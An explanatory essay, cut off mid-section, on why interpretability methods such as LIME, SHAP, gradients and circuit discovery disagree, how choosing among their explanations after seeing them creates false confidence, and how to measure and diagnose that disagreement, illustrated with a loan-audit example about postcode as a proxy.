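# Choosing among interpretability methods that disagree, and avoiding cherry-picked explanations

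## How picking an explanation after seeing several creates false confidence

Interpretability methods produce explanations of why a machine learning model behaved as it did, usually on a single input. Different methods often give different explanations for the same model and input. Someone who reads all the explanations before choosing one will tend to keep the one that fits what they already thought. They, or whoever reads their report, will then be more certain than the evidence allows.

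Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan, and an auditor has to find out whether the refusal depended on the applicant's postcode. This matters because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or wealth, so a model that relies on it can discriminate even if neither is an input. The auditor cannot tell whether it used the postcode by inspecting the model directly, so they use explanation methods.

### The kinds of explanation

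The auditor will most often have an attribution, which is a list of numbers for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each feature its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which features could be added. Gradient methods measure how fast the prediction changes when each input changes slightly.

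*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for putting attributions into refusal letters. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses a Shapley calculation to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest shares as the principal reasons. Someone has to choose the grouping and the reference profile, and either choice could change whether the letter mentions postcode.

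If the model is a neural network, the auditor may also train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether the network's internal activations carry some piece of information. A probe that recovers the postcode shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the network used it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this gap among the field's recurring sources of false findings.

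A circuit is a more ambitious explanation. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out one behaviour. One way to look for circuits is activation patching, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method step by step. The analyst runs the model on a corrupted input (perhaps the same application with another postcode), restores one component's activation from the original run, and records how much of the original behaviour returns. Components that restore much of the behaviour become candidates for the circuit.

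Finally, counterfactual explanations are changed versions of the input that would have received a different decision. They are easy to read, and there are usually many of them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which a woman who earns €25,000 a year is refused a loan. Any of five different sets of changes would have got her the loan, and three of them include changing her gender to male. All five are true of the model, so someone could show her one of the two that leave out gender without saying anything false.

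### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that readers of explanations tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes. An explanation that attributes a loan refusal to low income and a short job history is plausible because a human loan officer might have given the same reasons. It would be just as plausible if the model had refused the loan based on postcode alone.

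They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether the answer was correct, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model.

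In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw a prediction with its explanation tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was right, though they were somewhat more confident in the correct ones. Specialists do no better when they have to choose between explanations. In the user study in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 25 practitioners saw pairs of explanations of the same prediction and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They based 32% of their choices on a match with intuition and another 33% on the method's theory or publication date. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

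A useful check must be able to show that an explanation is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the test must therefore rest on something the explanation cannot influence, which rules out the reader's sense that it sounds right. Such checks rarely single out one method, however. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the model, the task and the input. The auditor is still left with several imperfect explanations and is free to choose among them.

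### Where the choice comes from

Several methods can explain the same model, and they can disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME ranked home ownership first among the features of a credit-risk model, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

Models can also fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features, so the lender could have trained an equally accurate model with a different explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models making equivalent predictions can differ in this way, based on 93,510 pairwise comparisons over 24 datasets.

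Even a single method can produce different explanations depending on its settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings of circuit discovery on one small language model, using only values from published implementations, and found that two settings drawn at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time.

These choices multiply, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out for related research. Six methods, five equally accurate models and three settings make 90 specifications, or complete sets of analysis choices. An auditor who hopes to clear the lender needs only one of the 90 to support that conclusion.

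### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the model does use postcode, and the auditor counts a feature as important if it is among the three largest attributions. Assume, for illustration, that each of six methods has a 20% chance of leaving postcode out of its top three, independently of the others. An auditor who chose one method beforehand would miss postcode 20% of the time. The chance that all six methods include postcode is 0.8⁶ = 26%, so an auditor who runs all six before choosing has a 74% chance of finding at least one explanation that omits it. With three settings for each method there are 18 runs, and if these are also independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁸ = 98%.

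How much such an explanation should persuade a reader depends on how often it would also appear if the model did not use postcode. The last column below uses Bayes' rule, assuming that a method leaves postcode out 90% of the time when the model does not use it and that the reader starts with even odds that the model uses it.

| How the auditor got an explanation without postcode | Chance of getting one if the model does use postcode | Belief that the model is innocent, starting from 50% |
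|---|---|---|
| One method, chosen beforehand | 20% | 82% |
| Any of four independent methods | 59% | 63% |
| Any of six independent methods | 74% | 58% |
| Any of 18 independent runs | 98% | 50% |

A reader who sees the explanation but not the search behind it will assume the first row applies and raise their confidence to 82%. If the auditor picked the explanation from 18 runs, the reader's confidence should hardly have changed. The difference is false confidence, and the reader can't detect it from the explanation alone.

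If the auditor had shown all six results, readers would have seen strong evidence against the lender. The one explanation that seemed to clear the lender left postcode out, but the other five included it. That pattern would arise 39% of the time when the model uses postcode and about 0.005% of the time when it does not.

Real methods break the independence assumption. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* found two pairs of gradient methods whose members agreed closely across models on tabular data. If the members of each pair always err together, the six methods count as only four, and the 74% falls to 59%. If all six always erred together, it would fall to 20%, the same as for one method. The settings of a single method presumably share many errors too, so 98% is better read as an upper bound.

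Correlation between methods therefore makes cherry-picking harder, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If six independent methods all left postcode out, that would almost prove the model doesn't use it. If the six share every error, the other five add nothing to the first, and the reader's confidence should stay at 82%.

### Why no one has to cheat

Psychologists studied the same problem some years earlier. By convention, a researcher calls a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which should produce a false alarm in only 5% of cases where there is no effect. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who took four common liberties: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the data, choosing whether to control for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. With all four,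 the false-alarm rate rose to 61%. To show the problem with real data, Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment and reported a significant finding that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth.

This practice is called p-hacking, and correlation between the results reduces the false alarms it produces, just as it does when choosing among explanations. Simmons and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 9.5% when testing two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, plus their average, compared with the 14.3% that three independent tests would give. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) found a rate of roughly 40% with ten uncorrelated outcomes, and lower rates as the correlation rose.

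Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with a wish for a particular result, not to malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem if they would have run a different one had the data looked different.

This could easily happen in the loan audit. Postcode might enter the model as several columns, one per district. The auditor runs SHAP once, finds that the columns' contributions have opposite signs, and reasonably adds them up. They cancel, so postcode drops out of the top three. If the contributions had all had the same sign, the auditor might just as reasonably have ranked the columns separately, and each would have been too small to make the top three. Postcode would have been missed either way, even though the auditor ran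 SHAP only once and wasn't looking for a particular result.

Three situations should be distinguished because they call for different remedies. One is honest drift, in which researchers favor the explanation that matches their expectations without meaning to. It is the easiest to imagine and the hardest to notice. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own researchers noticed they were rating a machine's highlighting as good when it marked the words they would have marked themselves.

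In motivated choice, a person wants a certain answer and scrutinizes unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. If an auditor accepts a first result that doesn't flag postcode, but reruns the analysis with another method when it does, that single rerun raises the chance of missing the model's use of postcode from 20% to 36%.

A lender deceives deliberately if it searches for an explanation that hides the role of postcode and withholds the rest. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that software can automate this search across equally accurate models, and notes that an analyst may end up with a convenient model "deliberately or not".

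A reader of the finished report usually cannot tell which of these happened, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them. A written plan and full disclosure work well against drift and fairly well against motive, but Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that their own disclosure rules will not stop a determined liar.

### Choosing afresh for each applicant

Picking the most convincing explanation for each refusal is the worst policy available to an auditor, though it may seem more careful. Suppose an auditor has a hundred refusals in which postcode did matter, and the same six independent methods, whose misses are also independent from one applicant to the next. One method fixed beforehand omits postcode in about 20 of the hundred explanations. Running all six and adopting the most flattering method for the whole batch raises that to about 25, and picking the most flattering explanation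 for each applicant raises it to 74.

An auditor who uses one method for all applicants cannot keep the explanations that miss the model's use of postcode and replace the ones that catch it. The explanations are also comparable, because when two applicants receive different reasons, the difference cannot come from a switch of method. The chosen method might miss postcode every time, but testing it on a model already known to use postcode will reveal an error that consistent. Such a test cannot validate a choice of method made separately for each applicant.

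Choosing a method separately for each input can still be reasonable. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used several attribution methods to mark the most important words in a text, masked each method's words in turn, and kept the selection that changed the model's output most. On all four datasets, the words chosen this way were significantly more comprehensive (the prediction depended on them more) than those from any one method used throughout. They were significantly more sufficient (closer to being enough for the prediction by themselves) in 18 of 24 comparisons.

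The result on comprehensiveness is weaker than it looks, since the score and the selection rule both measure nearly the same thing, the effect of masking the chosen words. Sufficiency is a fairer test, though it also involves deleting parts of the text. The procedure guards against cherry-picking because the researchers fixed the rule in advance and the rule ignores what the words mean. An auditor could adopt a similar rule instead of choosing whichever explanation looks right for a given applicant.

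An auditor can guard against this by making the choices before the results can influence them. The auditor first tests the tools on models whose workings are already known and discards those that fail, then commits in writing to the question, the methods and the decision rule. The auditor then runs every specification in the plan across models and settings, combines the results by the rule, and reports their spread along with the answer. If the lender has supplied its own explanation, the auditor also checks how the lender chose it.

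## Measuring how far explanations disagree

An auditor who runs several methods needs to measure how far their explanations differ, because larger differences make it easier to pick a convenient explanation. Readers need to know which measure the auditor used, because "the methods broadly agreed" could mean that the methods named the same features, ranked them in the same order, or only agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the model's output.

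### What data scientists count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, who all used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict.

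The interviewees mentioned four kinds of disagreement between explanations. The most common, which 84% mentioned, was a different set of top features, usually among the first five or ten. Next, 76% mentioned disagreement about the direction of a feature's effect. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Another 72% mentioned the order of the top features, and 64% mentioned the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

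Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that attribution values from different methods are not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a predicted probability. The six measures that Krishna and colleagues built from the interviews therefore compare only which features appear, their order, and their signs.

### The six measures on one pair of explanations

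Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal. Each gives a feature a plus sign if it pushed the model towards refusing and a minus sign if it pushed the model towards approving.

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | postcode (−) |
| 3 | postcode (+) | debt (−) |

Four of the measures compare the top k features of each explanation, ranked by the absolute value of their attributions. The other two compare how the explanations order any set of features the auditor selects. Here k is 3 and the selected set is all three features.

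| Measure | What it computes | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both explanations | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both at the same rank and with the same sign | 1/3 |
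| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over the selected features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

Only income keeps the same rank in A and B, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and debt each keep their sign, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only income keeps both its rank and its sign. Of the three possible pairs of features, A and B order only debt and postcode differently.

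Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The differences here are 0, 1 and 1, so the coefficient is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings, while the other five measures run from 0 to 1.

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as non-trivial when rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. By that standard, A and B agree perfectly on features and narrowly pass on rank correlation, but fail on the other four measures. The same study also uses weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit to features whose ranks differ by only one or two places. A and B score 7/9 (0.78) on this measure, compared with 0.33 on plain rank agreement. An auditor who chooses a measure after seeing the scores can therefore cherry-pick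 the amount of disagreement, even after reporting every explanation.

These scores also need to be compared with chance. Feature agreement is 1 in the example only because there are three features and k is 3. With k at 2, A's top features are income and debt, B's are income and postcode, and the score falls to 1/2. Two random rankings of n features share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k. Their expected rank agreement is 1/n, their expected pairwise agreement is 1/2, and their expected rank correlation is zero. A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore far above the chance level of 0.05 for the top five of a hundred features, but about equal to the chance level of 0.71 for the top five of seven.

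### Matching the measure to the audit question

If the lender's refusal letters list four reasons, feature agreement at k = 4 is a natural metric to start with, because it shows how many of the listed features would stay on the list if the lender switched methods. Rank agreement matters only if the letter lists its reasons in order of importance.

For the postcode question, sign matters more than feature agreement or rank correlation, which both ignore it. A refusal letter lists features that counted against the applicant, so a letter based on A could include postcode and a letter based on B could not.

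Pairwise rank agreement suits questions about particular features, such as whether postcode counted for more than income, but its result depends heavily on which features the auditor selects. A and B agree completely if the auditor selects only income and postcode, and disagree completely if the auditor selects only debt and postcode. Rank correlation is better for questions about the whole ranking, such as when a developer wants to remove the least important inputs. Signed rank agreement is very strict, so it is most useful for checking whether someone else can reproduce a published explanation with the same method.

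All six measures summarise several features at once, but the auditor cares only about postcode. It therefore helps to record separately, for every method, whether postcode reached the top three and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. In the example, postcode reached the top three both times, but with opposite signs.

When the auditor reruns one method, the attribution values are comparable, so the distance between them can be reported, but distance alone can hide changes in rank. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs stayed close in distance while the order of the features changed. Many of the features had small attributions, so a modest fluctuation could have been enough to reorder them. If postcode and the feature below it are nearly tied for third place, postcode dropping out of the top three on the next run means little.

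### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods on four datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features), perturb the input. The other four use gradients. Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient unchanged, Gradient×Input multiplies it by the feature's value, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline to the input. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement they found.

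The first dataset, COMPAS, has seven features and concerns the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than the same order. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers measured it on the top five of the seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

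Disagreement was often stronger on German Credit, a lending dataset with 20 features. But the number of features doesn't seem to be the main cause, since disagreement changed little overall when the researchers added datasets with up to 128 features. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. For text, the researchers used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences, to sort news items by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared in both explanations at the same rank. But some gradient methods shared many of their top words. For example, Vanilla Gradient and Gradient×Input had a feature agreement of 0.61.

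Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had already found low agreement on text in *Order in the Court*. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants. DeepLIFT scores features by how far they move the network's activations from those on a reference input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.27, which means two methods ordered about 63% of word pairs alike, compared with 50% by chance.

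Separated by model, the average was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models). On the same dataset of film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 when explaining the recurrent network's judgements and 0.05 when explaining DistilBERT's. An auditor who has seen two methods agree on one model should therefore not expect them to agree on another.

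Krishna and colleagues found both their highest and their lowest agreement on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to regions of an image called superpixels, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Gradient methods, which score individual pixels, showed almost no agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two comparisons differ in both the methods and the size of the unit scored, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered. The researchers suspect it was the size of the unit. An image has far fewer superpixels than pixels, so two methods have fewer items to rank differently.

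### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

In a user study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 practitioners, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed, and in 68% of responses participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants said in 38% of cases that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it, compared with 7% for Gradient×Input. Their reasons for choosing KernelSHAP mostly concerned its reputation or their own habits. The most common was that SHAP suits tabular data (36%), followed by familiarity (25%) and a belief that it is the better algorithm overall (14%). The quality of the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients accounted for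 86% of the reasons for choosing that method.

None of this is evidence that KernelSHAP was right about these defendants. The participants had no correct explanation to compare its explanations with, and KernelSHAP agreed with the other methods less than LIME did on both COMPAS and the news data. On the news data, its average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME.

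Industry participants favoured SHAP more strongly than academics did (80% against 60%) and appealed more often to a method's theory, while academics relied more on intuition. Two careful auditors could easily choose different explanations for these reasons, and each could consider the choice principled. A shared preference for SHAP would make their choices predictable, but a lender who knew of that preference and had seen SHAP's results for its own model could then propose SHAP as the standard method.

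### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* is the closest recent match to the loan audit. Pratama and Tseng trained a credit-risk model on 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features. However, the model has only 17 input columns, so two random rankings would share about six of their top ten on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time.

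The methods agreed much less on the highest-ranked features. Only one feature, the loan as a share of income, appeared in both top threes, ranked first by SHAP and third by LIME. LIME's first feature, home ownership, was eleventh under SHAP. Among the eight features that the two top tens shared, Kendall's τ was 0.43, meaning that the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. A lender could truthfully report 80% agreement from this study by citing the top tens, while a critic could cite the top threes, which had only one feature in common.

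These are also global rankings, averaged over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, and an average can hide disagreement about a single refusal. A ranking that uses only the size of each attribution omits its direction, and a refused applicant needs to know whether a feature counted for or against them. Under SHAP, income had its more common sign for only 53% of the applicants, so it pushed the prediction one way almost as often as the other.

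Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show that changing the explanation method can also reverse a comparison between models. They fine-tuned three image networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the part of each image that a method highlighted overlapped with the part it had highlighted before fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 looked more stable (0.69 against 0.64). The third network was last with both methods. Elangovan and Ting point out that a developer could choose the method that makes its own product look more stable.

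Researchers have started to compare explanations of language models other than attributions to input words. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two automated circuit-finding methods on five models and six tasks. Both methods approximate activation patching by multiplying the change in a component's activation by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that change. Yet their scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

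Li and Subramani compared the circuits themselves using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, so if they were of equal size, they would share about 37% of their components. The Jaccard index is lower than feature agreement for the same overlap, so the 80% agreement between SHAP and LIME would be a Jaccard index of 0.67.

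Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This should worry an auditor. That method's circuits were also barely specific to their tasks. Disabling the circuit it found for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits it found for other tasks. Many of the shared components appear to be ones that the model needs for almost everything.

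Training-data attribution explains a model's output by scoring how much each training document contributed to it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 such methods on seven language models. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. For each pair of methods, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from one method's scores which of two documents the other method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs within the same family. For pairs from different families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

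Here too the choice of measure changed the result. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training document using second derivatives, had almost no rank correlation with simpler gradient methods, yet a classifier could predict either method's pairwise choices well from the other's scores. Schoenegger and Roth infer that the second derivatives change the scores but preserve information about which documents matter more. This test is lenient, because the classifier fits a new weight for every output and that weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would count as perfectly predictable. An auditor who wants to know whether two methods would name the same documents should instead compare the documents each method ranks highest.

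Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that someone acting in bad faith could use the pattern of agreement they found to pick a method that supports a desired claim after others had failed to. None of the language models in these studies has more than eight billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest current models.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Methods often agree because they do nearly the same calculation. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the two pairs that agreed closely were Vanilla Gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. The average agreement across all pairs of methods therefore depends on which methods the auditor included.

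Neely and colleagues kept this effect out of their averages by leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. According to their published figures, including the two omitted pairs would have raised the average τ for DistilBERT from 0.11 to 0.19 without changing any of the explanations. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for every pair of methods and stating which ones are related. Voting among the methods would have the same weakness, because a family of three related methods would get three votes.

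Related methods can also agree on a wrong explanation. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested whether six attribution methods, applied to two text classifiers, systematically prefer certain words or positions, for example by marking commas and full stops as the most important tokens. Two methods with the same preference would agree on those tokens whether or not the model relied on them.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether explanations that agree are more likely to be correct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained a probe, a small neural network that used 116 of these features from the language model GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review was positive. SHAP, Integrated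 Gradients and Gradient×Input ranked the features' importance to this probe similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

The researchers then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The three methods' rankings correlated with the size of these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative, and none of these differed significantly from zero.

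In a second version of the experiment, the probe was linear, which makes the three methods algebraically identical, so they agreed perfectly. Their scores again had no detectable correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.05), while the probe's raw weights, a cruder measure, had a correlation of 0.41. An auditor who trusted the majority would have rejected the only ranking that correlated with direction.

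A weakness of the experiment is that the attributions explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. Some of the mismatch may be due to the probe using information that GPT-2 does not use to choose between the two words. If so, the three methods might have agreed with each other and described the probe accurately, but still misled anyone who took them as explanations of GPT-2.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Earlier work had judged attention weights (a transformer's internal weighting of its input words) by how well they matched other explanations. Neely and colleagues objected that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful to it. Without an independently known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)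 adds that many of the methods being compared calculate different quantities, often from different baselines, so agreement would be surprising. If A measured postcode's effect against an average applicant and B measured it against an approved one, both could be right about its sign even if they disagree.

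## Finding out why two methods disagree

Two explanations can disagree even when the model is simple enough to read. Suppose the lender's risk score is 3 × debt + 2 × postcode risk, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 8. An applicant with a debt of 1 and a postcode risk of 3 scores 9, so the lender refuses them.

| Calculation | Debt | Postcode | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
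| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How much the score rises per unit of each feature |
| Attribution against a baseline of (0, 0) | 3 | 6 | What makes this score 9 when the baseline's is 0 |
| Attribution against an average applicant at (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | What makes this score 9 when the average applicant's is 6 |

For this model, a feature's attribution against a baseline is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline value. Postcode ranks second by gradient and first against the zero baseline. Against the average applicant, its attribution is zero because the average applicant has the same postcode risk as this one. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things.

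The zero in the last row means that postcode does not separate this applicant from the average one. The refusal still depended on postcode, because with a postcode risk of 2 the same applicant would have scored 7 and got the loan.

The gradient can mislead in a different way, because it depends on the feature's units. If the lender multiplied its postcode risk values by ten, the weight would fall from 2 to 0.2 without changing anyone's score. The contribution against the zero baseline would still be 6.

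Common methods produce each of these rows. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, on a linear model, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input return the weights multiplied by the inputs. SHAP with an average applicant as its reference gives the third row.

### The choices that define an attribution method

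*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices and bases a reporting checklist on them. Each method depends on only some of these choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model's output is when some features are missing | SHAP and its variants |
| Reference | Whom the method compares the applicant with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
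| Path | The route from the reference to the applicant | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | How a network's output is divided as the method works back through the layers | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |

The path matters when features act together. Suppose the score were debt × postcode risk, with both equal to 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. Raising debt first has no effect because postcode risk is still 0, so postcode risk gets all the credit when it rises afterwards. In the opposite order, debt gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients raises both together, and the Shapley value averages the two orders. Both methods give each feature ½, and the credits total 1 in every case.

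A path method can also disagree with the gradient where the model's response has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The gradient there is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 0.993 to it, the whole change in the output.

Conservation rules ensure that the attributions add up to the right total, but they don't ensure that the model uses every feature that receives a share. Under some propagation rules, layer-wise relevance propagation can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. If it is the only method that identifies postcode as important, an auditor should check the finding by changing the postcode and rerunning the model.

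### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The value function causes much of the confusion about SHAP. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. Since most models cannot run with features missing, the method has to fill them in, and there are two main ways to do so:

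- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The method keeps the applicant's values for S and draws the remaining features, R, from the whole population.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The method draws the remaining features only from people who share the applicant's values for S.

Some researchers call these interventional and observational. They coincide when the features are independent, and generally differ when the features are correlated.

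We can see why by returning to the original score and assuming that debt and postcode risk have the same variance, a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5. The population average is still (0, 3), so someone with a debt of 1 has an expected postcode risk of 3.5.

| Features the model has | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Debt only | 9 | 10 |
| Postcode only | 6 | 6 |
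| Both | 9 | 9 |

The marginal Shapley values are 3 for debt and 0 for postcode. For the conditional values, adding debt raises the output by 4 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so debt gets the average, 3.5. Adding postcode changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, so postcode gets −0.5. Postcode counts in the applicant's favour under the conditional method because people with this much debt usually live in riskier postcodes.

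Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. If the lender dropped postcode and used only 3 × debt, an applicant with a debt of 1 and a postcode risk of 4 would have a marginal value of 0 for postcode but a conditional value of 0.75. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this effect in health data on 25,535 people (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). Their linear model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but body mass index still had a nonzero conditional value.

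Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values suit questions about the world that produced the data. In one test, they trained a linear model on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. That result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly that feature's marginal value.

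In their other, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

An auditor who asks whether the lender's formula uses postcode therefore needs marginal values. Conditional values can help an auditor find out whether the score depends on postcode indirectly, through correlated features. But a non-zero conditional value does not show that the lender did anything wrong, since any legitimate feature that varies by postcode could produce it. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies for postcode.

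*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when features are correlated, marginal averaging runs the model on combinations of feature values well outside its training data, where its output is extrapolation. Conditional values avoid most of these combinations but are much harder to compute, because they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, offers both kinds, so two auditors could both report "SHAP values" from TreeSHAP and have calculated different things.

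### Interactions, and splitting the input space

Methods also differ in how they treat interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Interactions are a property of the model, unlike correlations between features, which are a property of the data.

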